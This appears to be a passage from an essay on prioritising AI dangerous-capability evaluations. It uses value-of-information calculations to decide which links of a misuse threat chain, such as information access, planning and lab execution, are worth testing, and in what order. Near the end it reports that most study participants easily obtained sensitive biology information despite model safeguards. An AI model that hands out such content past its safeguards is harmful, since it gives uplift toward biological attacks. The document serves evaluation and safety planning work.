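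If the threshold were 0.15, learning the execution rate could change the decision, but learning any other single rate could not. If it were 0.1, even the information test could change the decision, because the present estimate is 0.09975 and an information rate of 0.98 would raise it to 0.103. But the company would gain little from that change, because adding safeguards and leaving them out are almost equally good so close to the threshold. The value of a test depends on how much better the new decision would be, as well as on how often the decision would change.

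Straub and colleagues give an example in which the information more likely to change a decision is worth less. A decision-maker chooses between three protection systems that cost €13 million, €15 million and €17 million. More expensive systems withstand heavier loads, and the middle one has the lowest total of cost and expected damage. Learning what loads to expect would change the choice 37% of the time and is worth €336,000 on average. Learning the exact strength of the cheapest system would change the choice 36% of the time but is worth €459,000 on average.

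This result may be surprising because the decision-maker doesn't plan to buy the cheapest system. Its strength doesn't affect the damage predicted for the system they plan to buy, so it would come last in a ranking of influences on that damage. But learning its strength is valuable because the cheapest system might be strong enough that buying it instead would save €2 million. Learning the strength of the system they plan to buy is worth only €81,000.

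The example also contains a large uncertainty that hardly matters. The cost of exceeding a system's capacity averages €30 million per unit of excess load, with a standard deviation of €10 million, but learning it exactly is worth only about €2,000 because it would almost never change the choice. Knowing the heaviest future load would be worth €1.88 million, but nobody can know that in advance.

For AI evaluators, the equivalent of the cheapest protection system might be a safeguard that the company has rejected. If the company plans to use an expensive safeguard because it doubts a cheaper one, testing the cheaper one could be more useful than testing the model again, even though the result would not change the estimated risk under the current plan.

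*Deciding with Thresholds* (Borgonovo and Cillo, 2017) considers decisions that compare a calculated risk with an acceptable level, such as whether to launch a space mission. It points out that importance measures don't show whether an event can change the decision. Different measures can also rank the same model inputs differently, so *Probabilistic sensitivity measures as information value* (Borgonovo and Plischke, 2021) proposes that a ranking should correspond to the value of information about the inputs.

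Shares of variance sometimes match the value of information. Straub and colleagues show that the match is exact when someone sets a continuous quantity to match an uncertain need and the loss grows with the square of the error. A company choosing the size of a monitoring team might face roughly that decision. The result applies to the variance of the need itself, not of its logarithm, and choosing between releasing a model and delaying it is a different kind of decision.

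In *Automated Causal Graph Extraction and Value-of-Information Prioritization for AI Biorisk Modelling*, Marx (2026) ranked the steps in one model of biological risk by Birnbaum importance and by value of information. He used language models to extract chains of events from a US biodefence report and estimate their probabilities. Among the intermediate steps, a decline in vaccine effectiveness ranked first by Birnbaum importance but around thirteenth by value of information. Contradictory policies between government agencies ranked around fortieth by Birnbaum importance but third by value of information.

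Marx built the model during a weekend hackathon and advises against basing decisions on its rankings. The language model gave only one set of estimates, and no human experts checked them. The exercise is therefore poor evidence about which biological risks matter, but it shows how far the two rankings can differ when both use the same chains and probabilities.

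## Calculating what a test of each link is worth

To calculate the value of information about a link, an evaluator needs to know the decision-maker's options and the loss from choosing the wrong one, neither of which Birnbaum importance includes.

The idea comes from business. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, developed ways to analyse the economics of sampling, including whether a sample is worth its cost. Five years later Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, considered a company bidding for a contract. The company knows only that the work will cost between 0 and 1 and that the lowest rival bid will be between 0 and 2. Howard calculated how much it should pay a clairvoyant to reveal either number. The range for the rival bid is only twice as wide, but knowing that bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost. A company that knows the rival bid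 can win the contract by bidding just below it. Knowing its own cost helps it avoid unprofitable work but not predict whether it will win.

An evaluator can use the value of knowing a quantity for certain as an upper limit on the value of studying it. A real study leaves some doubt, so it can't be worth more.

### From perfect information to a real test

Health economists use this method to decide whether a treatment needs another trial before a health service pays for it. *Value of Information Analytical Methods* (Rothery, Strong and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard formulas. In these, U(d, θ) is the payoff from choosing option d when the uncertain quantities have the values θ. E is an average over whatever is still uncertain, and "max" is the payoff of the best option.

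The expected value of perfect information, or EVPI, is the value of learning everything:

EVPI = E[max U(d, θ)] − max E[U(d, θ)]

The two terms differ only in whether the decision-maker learns θ before choosing. In the first term, they can choose the best option for the actual value of θ, while in the second they have to choose the option that is best on average.

The expected value of partial perfect information, or EVPPI, is the value of learning one quantity exactly, such as whether a particular link holds. Call that quantity θᵢ:

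EVPPI = E[max E[U(d, θ) | θᵢ]] − max E[U(d, θ)]

The inner average covers everything the decision-maker still doesn't know after learning θᵢ. The outer average is needed because the evaluator has to judge the test before knowing its result.

A real test gives an imperfect result, X. Its value is the expected value of sample information, or EVSI:

EVSI = E[max E[U(d, θ) | X]] − max E[U(d, θ)]

The net value of a test is its EVSI minus its cost. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) describes how funders can rank proposed studies by this figure. The paper counts as costs both the money spent on a trial and the poorer outcomes of patients who receive the worse treatment while it runs. An AI company might similarly count the cost of delaying a release.

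EVPPI is an upper bound on EVSI, so an evaluator can reject some tests before working out how accurate they are. If perfect knowledge of a link is worth less than a study of it costs, the study isn't worth running, however accurate it is.

### Perfect tests of the four links

In the four-link example, the links hold with probabilities of 0.95 (information), 0.7 (planning), 0.3 (execution) and 0.5 (effect), and testing them costs 0.1, 1, 3 and 20 respectively. The company must decide whether to buy safeguards, which cost 10 and stop the attack completely. Without safeguards, a completed attack causes a loss of 100. These last two numbers are also invented.

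The chain holds with probability 0.09975, so the expected loss without safeguards is 9.975. That is slightly less than the safeguards' cost of 10, so a company that minimizes expected cost will leave them out. A risk-averse company would probably buy them, but the standard calculation assumes risk neutrality.

Suppose the company can run a perfect test of the execution link. There is a 70% chance that the link breaks, in which case the company needs no safeguards and loses nothing. If the link holds, which has a 30% chance, the probability of the whole chain rises to 0.3325 and the expected loss to 33.25, so the company pays 10 for safeguards. On average it pays 0.3 × 10, or 3, compared with 9.975 without the test. The test is therefore worth 6.975.

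| Link tested | Expected loss if the link holds | Value of a perfect test | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 10.5 | 0.475 | 0.1 | 0.375 |
| Planning | 14.25 | 2.975 | 1 | 1.975 |
| Execution | 33.25 | 6.975 | 3 | 3.975 |
| Effect | 19.95 | 4.975 | 20 | −15.025 |

The execution test is worth the most, both before and after subtracting the cost of each test. The effect test is worth more than the planning test but costs far more than it could save. The company could have rejected the effect test without calculating its value, because even perfect knowledge of the whole chain is worth only 8.98. With that knowledge, the company would pay for safeguards only in the 9.975% of cases where the chain holds, at a cost of 0.9975 averaged over all cases.

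### Why the link most likely to break wins before costs

Execution is also the link most likely to break. Let S be the cost of safeguards and q the probability that the tested link holds. Let R now be the expected loss without safeguards, which is the probability that every link holds multiplied by the loss from an attack.

Without a test, the company chooses the cheaper option and expects to pay the smaller of S and R. After a perfect test, it pays nothing if the link breaks. If the link holds, that link no longer lowers the probability of the chain, so the expected loss rises from R to R/q and the company pays the smaller of S and R/q. This happens with probability q, so the average payment is the smaller of qS and R. The value of the test is the difference:

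Value = min(S, R) − min(qS, R)

If safeguards are the default, S is no greater than R, and the test is worth (1 − q)S because the company saves the price of the safeguards whenever the link breaks.

If the default is to leave safeguards out, R is smaller than S and the test is worth R − qS, or zero if that is negative. With the test, the company avoids the expected loss R but pays for safeguards whenever the link holds.

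In both cases, testing a link with a lower q is worth more, unless both tests are worth zero. The other links matter only through R, which is the same whichever link the company tests. Before costs, a perfect test of the link most likely to break is therefore at least as good as a perfect test of any other link. This supports the simple rule of testing that link, but only when the company runs a single perfect test and has two options, and the links are yes-or-no and independent.

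Under the formula, a test is worth most when S equals R, where the company is indifferent between its two options. The test's value rises as the price of safeguards increases from zero to R, then falls, reaching zero at R/q. If safeguards cost 20 in the example, a perfect execution test is worth 3.975 and perfect tests of the other three links are worth nothing. Even if a test showed that the effect link held, the expected loss would be 19.95, so the company still wouldn't pay 20 for safeguards.

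The example makes testing look especially valuable because a test is worth most when the two options cost the same, and here they nearly do: safeguards cost 10, and the expected loss without them is 9.975. A company whose options are further apart has less to gain from testing.

The result also depends on the assumption that safeguards stop every attack. If they stopped only four attacks in five, they would prevent an expected loss of 7.98, which would replace R in the formula. The execution test would still have a net value of 1.98, but the planning test would then be worth slightly less than it costs.

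### Learning a success rate instead

These figures apply only if the tested link either holds or breaks. If a study can establish only what proportion of attackers get past the link, its result is worth much less, even if the proportion is exact.

This calculation uses the ranges from the earlier comparison of the rules, such as 0.1–0.5 for execution, and treats every rate within a range as equally likely. If the execution rate turned out to be 0.5, the top of its range, the expected loss would be 16.6, and adding safeguards would save the company 6.6. If execution were certain to succeed, safeguards would save 23.25. The company gains less from a test when the possible findings are less extreme.

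| Link | Value of learning whether it holds | Value of learning its success rate | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.475 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| Planning | 2.975 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Execution | 6.975 | 1.65 | 3 |
| Effect | 4.975 | 0.49 | 20 |

None of the four tests is now worth its cost. Recruiting more participants for the execution test wouldn't help, because even a study that revealed the exact rate would be worth only 1.65. Doubling both the loss and the cost of safeguards would double the values in the third column. Planning would then have the highest net value, at 0.76, compared with 0.30 for execution.

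An evaluator should therefore settle, before calculating anything, whether a probability of 0.3 expresses doubt about one group or a success rate across many.

Because the chain here is a product of independent links, the evaluator can vary one link and hold the others at their averages, a shortcut that Rothery and colleagues confirm works for such models. If links share a capability, the evaluator usually needs a simulation with two loops. The outer loop picks a possible value for the link. The inner loop holds that value fixed, draws many values for everything else and records the average payoff of each option. The computer notes the best option, then repeats the process with another value for the link. EVPPI is the average payoff of those best choices minus the payoff of the single option that is best overall. Rothery and colleagues warn that too few draws in the inner loop can bias the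 estimate.

### When the test makes mistakes

Suppose again that a link either holds or breaks, and that the execution study gives a positive result, meaning the link appears to hold, in 60% of cases where it holds and 10% of cases where it breaks.

Out of 1,000 such situations, the link would hold in 300, and the study would give a positive result in 180 of them. It would also give a positive result in 70 of the 700 situations where the link breaks. So 72% of the 250 positive results would be right, and 16% of the 750 negative results would be wrong.

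After a positive result, the expected loss is 0.72 × 33.25, or 23.94, so the company buys safeguards for 10. After a negative result, the expected loss is 0.16 × 33.25, or 5.32, so the company doesn't buy them. The average cost is (0.25 × 10) + (0.75 × 5.32), or 6.49. The study is therefore worth 9.975 − 6.49, or 3.485, half as much as the perfect test. The study costs 3, so its net value is 0.485.

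A perfect planning test has a net value of 1.975, so planning is now the link to test. This holds even if the planning test gives the right answer only nine times out of ten, since that test is worth 2.38, or 1.38 after its cost.

Mistakes cost the company in two ways. Let a be the proportion of true cases that the study detects and b the proportion of false alarms. If the company follows the result, its average cost is

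S × [qa + (1 − q)b] + (1 − a)R

The first part is the cost of safeguards after every positive result, including false alarms. The second is the expected loss from true cases that the study misses. The study's value is the smaller of S and R, minus the sum of these two parts, or zero if the sum is larger.

The evaluator can also solve this formula for the detection rate the execution study would need. If false alarms stay at 10%, the study has to detect 53% of true cases to cover its cost and 81% to match the perfect planning test. The earlier version of the study, which detected only 40%, would be worth 2.09, less than it costs. Evaluators may find it easier to judge whether a study would detect four true cases in five than to give its exact error rates.

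### When more is at stake

As the possible loss grows, a perfect test becomes more valuable up to a point, but the value of an imperfect test can fall to zero.

| Loss from an attack | Decision without a test | Value of a perfect execution test | Value of the imperfect execution study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | No safeguards | 1.99 | 0.49 |
| 100 | No safeguards | 6.98 | 3.49 |
| 150 | Safeguards | 7 | 1.52 |
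| 200 | Safeguards | 7 | 0 |
| 10,000 | Safeguards | 7 | 0 |

At a loss of 10,000, the expected loss without safeguards is 997.5, so the company would buy them for 10 without a test. A positive result only confirms that decision. After a negative result, the link still has a 16% chance of holding and the whole chain has a 5.3% chance, so the expected loss is 532, which is still more than the safeguards cost. The company buys the safeguards whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing.

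For a negative result to change the decision, the study would have to miss fewer than about 0.6% of cases where the link holds. To cover its cost as well, it would have to miss fewer than about 0.3%. Even the 0.6% rate would be difficult to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, an evaluator would have to try the study on about 470 cases where the link was known to hold, without a single miss.

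The imperfect study is worth nothing once the loss exceeds 188, far below 10,000, and it covers its cost only when the loss is between about 92 and 113. Outside that range, the company's best choice is clear enough that the study would change it too rarely to cover its cost, or never.

A study can still be worth running when the loss is large if the safeguards are also expensive. If the loss is 10,000 and the safeguards cost 1,000, every value in the original example rises a hundredfold. The imperfect execution study is then worth 348.5 and still costs 3. It also becomes a better choice than the perfect planning test, which is worth 297.5, because the difference in cost between the two tests now hardly matters. An execution study may therefore be of little use to a company deciding whether to add a cheap filter to a dangerous model, but it could be worth far more than it costs to a company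 deciding whether to withhold the model.

A study can also inform more than one decision. Health economists multiply the value per patient by the number of patients whose treatment the result could affect, giving less weight to those treated further in the future. An evaluator's equivalent of the number of patients is the number of releases for which the result stays relevant. With a loss of 100 and safeguards at 10, the imperfect execution study would be worth more than the perfect planning test if each result served four similar releases. The execution study would be worth 13.94, or 10.94 after its cost, compared with 10.90 for the planning test. This assumes that the execution result stays as relevant to newer models as the planning result does.

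### Ranking links with a language model

Calculating these values by hand is practical for four links but not for hundreds. Marx automated the work in his April 2026 model of biological risk. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, read the 2024 National Blueprint for Biodefense and wrote out chains of events, each with a source, one to five intermediate steps and a harmful outcome.

The chains overlapped, so the pipeline had to merge steps that described the same event. It looked for pairs of steps with similar wording, and a language model proposed a single label for each pair. A second call to the same model scored each proposed merger from 0 to 10, and the pipeline accepted those that scored 8 or more and didn't create a loop. In a check on 100 pairs, the scoring model accepted 74% of the correct mergers and 16% of the incorrect ones. Marx concluded that the cut-off was too strict to simplify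 the network much. He also warned that the model may have approved its own proposals too readily, since both calls used the same one.

Next, a language model took the place of the experts. It estimated a low, middle and high probability for each step, given that something leading to it has occurred. It also estimated the harm from each outcome in dollars. A simulation then drew values from these ranges and ranked the steps in three ways.

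Betweenness centrality measures how often a step lies on the shortest path between two others, so it depends only on the shape of the network. Marx calculated Birnbaum importance as the difference in expected harm between a step occurring and not occurring. His EVPPI is the expected fall in harm from knowing a step's probability before choosing an intervention.

| Rank among intermediate steps | Centrality | Birnbaum importance | EVPPI |
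|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Index case undetected | Vaccine effectiveness decline | Unmitigated first-wave transmission |
| 2 | Human pathogen spillover | Variant re-importation | Uncontrolled first wave |
| 3 | Vaccine effectiveness decline | Unmitigated first-wave transmission | Interagency policy contradiction |

An undetected index case (the first person infected) ranks first by centrality but is missing from the top 50 by Birnbaum importance and from the 27 steps in the EVPPI ranking. Centrality doesn't account for likelihood or harm, so it seems the least useful of the three for choosing a test. The other two rankings agree more closely at the top, where unmitigated first-wave transmission is third by Birnbaum importance and first by EVPPI.

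The lack of expert checks is not the only reason to heed Marx's warning against acting on these rankings. He is not an expert on biological risk and could not judge the quality of the chains. The language models' safety filters repeatedly blocked biological content, so the network may leave out some of the most serious risks. The paper also doesn't list the interventions that the EVPPI calculation compares, so readers can't tell what decision the ranking is supposed to improve.

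Even an accurate version of this ranking would be of limited help in choosing an AI evaluation, because most of the steps are public health failures, such as delays in authorising a vaccine. Of the 27 steps in the EVPPI ranking, only the large-scale production of tailored anti-vaccine content is clearly something an AI system might do. An evaluator could still use the pipeline to produce a first list of links, then remove those that no test of an AI system could address and ask experts about the rest.

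### Do invented inputs make the ranking worthless?

An obvious objection to these calculations is that rankings based on guessed probabilities are no more reliable than the guesses. Nobody knows whether the execution link has a 30% chance of holding, and calculating a test's value to three decimal places doesn't make that guess any better. Rothery and colleagues accept that the results always depend on how the analyst has described the decision and judged the uncertainties. Fenwick and colleagues report that few real decisions use the method even in medicine, where analysts often have trial data. They attribute this partly to a shortage of people who can do the analysis and partly to a perception that it is complex, is hard to interpret and misses important uncertainties.

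A related criticism is that decision analysis tends to assume a "small world", in which the model is complete and unbiased. A graduate student in operations research makes this point in an online discussion, *Value of Information*, and adds that people can't predict the results of their research very well before they have done any. Someone testing a link for the first time has this problem, because the error rates in the EVSI formula are also guesses.

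An incomplete model matters most when the stakes are high. Suppose safeguards cost 10, a successful attack causes a loss of 10,000, and the attacker has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding by a route the evaluator never drew. The expected loss from that route is 10, as much as the safeguards cost. If the chance is any higher, even a perfect test of the execution link is worthless, because the company should keep the safeguards even if the test shows that the link breaks. Using only the drawn chain, the evaluator would have valued that test at 7.

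Defenders of the method can reply that the evaluator has to choose a test somehow, and any choice relies on guesses about the same quantities. Writing the guesses down at least lets other people challenge them. Rothery and colleagues recommend giving every uncertain input a range, since using a single number means treating the input as known. They also suggest comparing models with different structures and reporting results for several values of the decision-maker's threshold. Marx could have checked his rankings similarly by rewording his questions to the language model. He says he would do this with a larger computing budget.

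The evaluator can also look for break-even values, where the best choice changes. With perfect tests and a loss of 100, the best test depends on the cost of safeguards as follows.

| Cost of safeguards | Best test |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | None |
| 2 to 3.6 | Information |
| 3.6 to 5 | Planning |
| 5 to 23.25 | Execution |
| Above 23.25 | None |

A company that knows only that its safeguards would cost between 6 and 20 has enough information to choose the execution test. Its estimate of the execution link's probability doesn't need to be precise either. If safeguards cost 10, a perfect execution test is the best choice for any probability between about 0.13 and 0.5, so two experts who put the probability at 0.15 and 0.45 should choose the same test even though their estimates differ by a factor of three.

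The case for the imperfect execution study is far more fragile. The study covers its cost only if the probability that execution holds is between about 0.27 and 0.33, and few evaluators could defend an estimate that precise. Even within that range, the planning test that is right nine times out of ten has a higher net value, so with the other inputs unchanged, no estimate of the execution probability would make the imperfect execution study the best choice.

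## Ordering several tests and testing the whole chain

An evaluator who can run only one test of the four-link chain should test execution. If several tests are possible, the evaluator can test one link at a time and stop at the first broken one, because a single broken link is enough to break the chain. Execution is then no longer the best link to test first.

### The ordering rule

A threat chain is what engineers call a series system, which works only if all its parts work. To learn at the lowest expected cost whether every link holds, the evaluator should run the tests in increasing order of cᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), where cᵢ is the cost of testing link i and pᵢ is the probability that the link holds. Reller (1987) explains in *Reliability Diagnostic Strategies for Series Systems Under Imperfect Testing* that this order starts with the test that has the greatest chance, per unit of cost, of ending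 the testing.

Mitten (1960), Boothroyd (1960) and Kadane (1969) found the rule independently, according to *Time-critical testing and search problems* (Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues, 2021). *Some Reliability Fault-Testing Models* (Butterworth, 1972) treated the series system as a special case of systems that work when enough of their parts do. By 2004, when Ünlüyurt reviewed the problem in *Sequential testing of complex systems*, it had applications in manufacturing, telecommunications and computing.

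The proof compares two neighbouring tests, i and j, somewhere in a sequence. Let A be the probability that every link tested before them holds, so that the evaluator gets this far. Testing i first adds an expected cost of A(cᵢ + pᵢcⱼ), because the evaluator pays for j only if i holds. Testing j first adds A(cⱼ + pⱼcᵢ). Swapping the two doesn't affect the other tests. The earlier ones have already happened, and the later ones go ahead only if both i and j hold, whichever came first. So i should come first if

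cᵢ + pᵢcⱼ < cⱼ + pⱼcᵢ

which rearranges to

cᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) < cⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)

If the tests are not in increasing order of their ratios, at least one neighbouring pair is in the wrong order, and swapping that pair lowers the expected cost. The evaluator can keep swapping such pairs until all the tests are in order.

| Link | Cost of the test | Probability that the link breaks | Ratio | Chance of needing the test |
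|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 | 1 |
| Planning | 1 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.95 |
| Execution | 3 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 0.665 |
| Effect | 20 | 0.5 | 40 | 0.1995 |

The expected cost of finding out whether the chain holds is 7.04, which is the sum of each test's cost multiplied by the chance of needing that test. In the opposite order, it would be 21.66, because the evaluator would always pay for the effect test.

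### Why the best single test comes third

The company has to decide whether to pay 10 for safeguards against an attack that would cost 100, and it can do so without knowing for certain whether the chain holds. In each plan below that includes tests, the company skips the safeguards if any test shows a break and buys them if every test shows that its link holds.

| Plan | Expected total cost |
|---|---|
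| No test and no safeguards | 9.975 |
| Execution only | 6.00 |
| Planning, then execution | 5.20 |
| Execution, then planning, then information | 5.32 |
| Information, then planning, then execution | 5.04 |
| All four, in order of their ratios | 8.03 |

In the cheapest plan, the three tests cost 3.045 on average. All three links hold with probability 0.1995, and the company then pays 10 for safeguards, which adds 1.995 to the average cost.

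The information test goes first because its result could make the other two tests and the safeguards unnecessary. Without it, the company expects to spend 5.20 on them. There is a 5% chance that the information link breaks and the company avoids that spending. The average saving is therefore 0.26, which is more than the 0.1 the test costs.

Testing execution provides most of the benefit. Testing it alone reduces the expected total by almost 4, adding planning reduces it by another 0.8, and adding information reduces it by only 0.16. If an evaluator runs only the information test, the company's expected total is 9.6, barely better than with no test.

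The information test also keeps its place only while the link has a reasonable chance of breaking. The test's ratio rises with the probability that the link holds. The test falls behind planning once that probability passes 0.97 and behind execution once it passes about 0.977. Above 0.99, the test isn't worth running anywhere in the sequence, because a chance below 1% of saving the 10 for safeguards is worth less than 0.1.

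### When the assumptions fail

The rule assumes that links are independent, that test results are always correct and that testing stops at the first break. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025), a follow-up review, covers cases where some of these assumptions fail.

Finding the best order is NP-complete when the links are dependent, which means that no known method is fast for every large system. This matters less for threat chains because they are short. Testing stops at the first failure, so what the evaluator knows before each test depends only on which links have passed. Ten links have 1,024 possible sets of passed links, few enough for a computer to work through them all.

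Mistakes are more serious because a false report of a break ends the testing. Suppose the information test detects every real break but also reports a false one in 5% of cases where the link holds. Starting with this test would then bring the expected total to 5.29, so the company would do better to skip it. If the evaluator repeats the test after a reported break, and the second test's errors are independent of the first's, the total falls to 5.06. The errors may not be independent if the repeat uses the same questions.

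Stopping at the first break is enough to rule out a harm along a single route. It is less suitable for a company that wants to know which of its safeguards work, because the later links go untested. When a link contains several routes, one success shows that the link holds, so the rule reverses. Ünlüyurt orders the tests in this case by increasing cost divided by the probability of success. In the earlier network example, if both routes cost the same to test, the evaluator should start with the one that works 40% of the time, not the one that works 30%.

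Some tests may have to come before others. For example, a laboratory study might need a plan written by participants in the planning study. Supplying a ready-made plan removes this constraint but changes what the laboratory study measures.

Running the tests one after another also takes longer. Agnetis and colleagues show that in their model the only reason to run tests simultaneously is to meet a deadline. Running all three at once would raise the company's expected total from 5.04 to 6.10, slightly above the total for testing execution alone. If the company is in a hurry, it could run the information and planning tests together and start the execution study only if both links hold, which gives an expected total of 5.09.

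Choosing the order doesn't require very precise estimates. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (Kalagnanam and Henrion, 2013) describes an experiment from around 1990 that applied a version of the rule to motorcycle repair, assuming that exactly one part was faulty. The rule reduced the expected time to find the fault by an average of 14% compared with the sequences that two mechanics recommended. It kept an advantage even when the estimates were wrong by a factor of up to about 2.5. The times were calculated from the mechanics' own estimates, so the experiment doesn't show how much time the rule would save in a real workshop. One of the mechanics rejected the new sequences because he preferred to follow the causal path through the engine. An evaluator might likewise feel that a threat chain should be tested from beginning to end. In the four-link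 example, that order is the same as the rule's, but in other chains the two can differ.

### When to stop

After each success, the evaluator should continue only if another test is worth more than it costs. As with a single test, the value of perfect information is the most that further testing could be worth. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) notes that stopping is certainly right once even perfect information would not be worth its cost.

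Suppose the first three links have held. The chain now has a 50% chance of holding, so the company would buy safeguards. A perfect effect test has a 50% chance of saving the 10 that the safeguards cost, so it is worth 5. The test costs 20, so the evaluator should stop testing.

If the company would otherwise buy safeguards at a cost of S, a perfect test is worth (1 − p)S, as before, so it pays for itself when its ratio, c/(1 − p), is below S. Information, planning and execution have ratios below 10, while effect has a ratio of 40. If the safeguards and the attack both cost a hundred times as much but test costs stayed the same, the effect test would be worth running too, but it would still come last.

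Looking only one test ahead can make an evaluator stop too early. Suppose safeguards cost 30. No single test is worth its cost, since even a perfect execution test is worth only 0.975 and costs 3. Yet running the three tests in order lowers the company's expected total from 9.975 to 9.03, because three successes clearly justify such expensive safeguards when one would not.

*An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013; first published in 1991) suggests a partial remedy for cases where no test is worth running alone. The evaluator ranks the tests by net value, then calculates what the first two are worth together, the first three, and so on. Here that leads to information, planning and execution. The calculation should allow for stopping early, because committing to all three tests would cost 4.1 and save only 3.99. The plan is worthwhile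 only because the evaluator can stop at the first break. The exact rule, which *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) gives for search problems, is to stop when no available step has a positive net value, even after allowing for the best use of everything that could follow.

The evaluator should also recalculate after each result, because a success at one link can change the estimate for another. In the earlier example where one ability helped with both planning and laboratory work, finding that planning holds would raise the probability that laboratory work holds from 0.1 to 0.16. Finding that laboratory work holds would raise the probability that planning holds from 0.5 to 0.8, so a planning test would be much less likely to find a break.

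The company should also redo the calculation for each new model. If the new model raised the probability that execution holds from 0.3 to above 0.7, the execution test would no longer be worth its cost of 3. The company should then buy safeguards as soon as the information and planning links have passed.

### What an end-to-end test adds

In an end-to-end test, one actor or system must complete the whole chain, or a long stretch of it. If links were independent and tests perfect, the company would learn nothing more from an end-to-end test of the first three links than from the sequence of separate tests. The end-to-end test would then be the better choice only if it cost less than 3.045, which is about the cost of the execution test alone. Since it includes execution, it would probably cost more. The case for end-to-end testing therefore depends on what separate tests miss.

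Tests of single links miss the handover from one link to the next. These tests usually start from a clean position, with a good plan or working access already supplied, while a real attacker has to start from whatever the previous step produced. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with a simulated household robot. Several of the robot's skills, such as grasping and opening doors, succeeded 77–100% of the time from clean starts. When it had to chain the same skills together, it almost never completed a task, and on average it got through about a fifth of the steps.

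Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps wouldn't by itself explain such a poor result. The ten tasks averaged about 12 steps, and a robot that passed each step independently 90% of the time would complete a 12-step task 28% of the time. Rui and colleagues found that a skill could meet its own goal and still leave the robot badly placed for the next one. For example, opening a door might move the next object out of view. They call their results preliminary because some skills had only six or seven trials, and skills and whole tasks had different completion criteria. The study also tested robots, not people following a plan, so it shows only that handovers can matter a great deal, not how often they would stop an attack.

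Multiplying the results of separate tests overestimates success across the whole chain when handovers between steps are poor. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents stay within their permitted bounds, estimates success over two stages by multiplying their scores. It calls the product an optimistic upper bound because a mistake at the first stage could spoil the second. But the product can also be too low when the same ability helps at both stages. In the earlier example of skilled and unskilled attackers, multiplying the pass rates gave 25%, although 41% got through both steps. An end-to-end test includes both effects, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate either.

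Handovers can also change whether the sequence of single-link tests is worth running. Suppose the handovers in the four-link chain fail half the time. The expected loss without safeguards then falls from 9.975 to 4.99, so the company would do slightly better with no tests and no safeguards than with the three-test plan, at 5.04. A perfect end-to-end test of the first three links and their handovers would be worth up to 3.99.

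### Finding out where the chain broke

Failing an end-to-end test may reveal little about the step an evaluator cares about. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), Shao, Fang and colleagues gave AI agents a simulated security task that tested whether they could find a piece of information, carry out several other steps and then reuse that information. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, succeeded in 5 of 15 runs. An evaluator who saw only that score might conclude that the model was bad at reusing information, even if the failures came from another step.

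But the researchers had placed checkpoints along the task, which showed that the model found the information in only six runs. It succeeded in five of those, so nine of the ten failures happened before the model had anything to reuse.

To check the cause, Shao and colleagues ran the task again with 92 matched versions. In one condition the model received a hint about how to communicate with the services it encountered, and in another it received an irrelevant message of the same length. Among the 87 usable pairs, the model found the information 95.4% of the time with the hint and 65.5% with the irrelevant message. This comparison is much stronger evidence about the cause than a guess based on reading a few failed runs.

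The researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. The same hint made this model less likely to find the information, and a substantial share of its failures now came later in the task. An evaluator who relied on the older model's results to decide which link to test in the newer one could have picked the wrong link.

Checkpoints and logs reduce the main disadvantage of end-to-end tests but don't remove it, because there is still little evidence about a late link if few runs reach it. Shao and colleagues had this problem when they first tried to help the model at the reuse stage. Only two of five matched pairs reached that stage in both conditions, and all those runs succeeded with or without help. To learn more about a late link, the evaluator has to test it separately or help more runs reach it.

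### Choosing between the two

End-to-end tests are especially useful for showing that a harm is possible. One complete success under realistic conditions shows that every link and handover can work. Without an end-to-end test, showing this would take several findings and an assumption about how they combine. A single success doesn't show how often an actor would succeed.

Ruling a harm out this way takes many attempts. In the biological example, the company would add safeguards if more than 2.5% of attempts succeeded. To be 95% confident that the rate was lower, an evaluator would need about 119 independent end-to-end attempts with no successes. Even if the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no successes in 119 attempts would be only 30%. Wet-laboratory trials have sometimes had only eight or ten participants. Testing each link separately can make better use of small samples, because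 each link will produce a mix of passes and failures even when hardly anyone would complete the whole chain.

How much of the chain evaluators can test, and how often, also depends on the domain. They can repeat an end-to-end cyber test many times because it needs no human participants. In biology, they can safely test only part of the chain, using proxy tasks, and each attempt may take a person weeks.

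An evaluator can also use single-link tests to decide whether an end-to-end test is needed. In the four-link example, the information and planning tests cost 1.05 on average and have a 33.5% chance of finding a break. Running them first is therefore cheaper if the end-to-end test costs more than about 3.1. If both links hold, the evaluator can run the end-to-end test with checkpoints, then separately test any late link that too few runs reached.

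## What tests of different links have found

The probabilities in the four-link example were invented, but researchers have measured how people and AI systems perform at some real links. The results differ greatly from link to link. AI systems have made novices much better at answering hard biology questions, but have not clearly changed how many novices complete difficult laboratory work. The newest systems can carry out long attacks on simulated computer networks without human help.

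### Information and planning

The largest measured uplift comes from an information-access link. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices problems from eight sets of computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices could use only the internet. Others also had AI models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four task sets that experts had attempted.

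The sample was small. Ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice tasks, switching between the two conditions from task to task. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding task each. The ratio also compares accuracy, not the number of people who get past the link, so it can't be used directly in the product formula.

The AI models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with their help, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. For a company that includes its safeguards as a link in the chain, this is evidence that the actor would often get past them.

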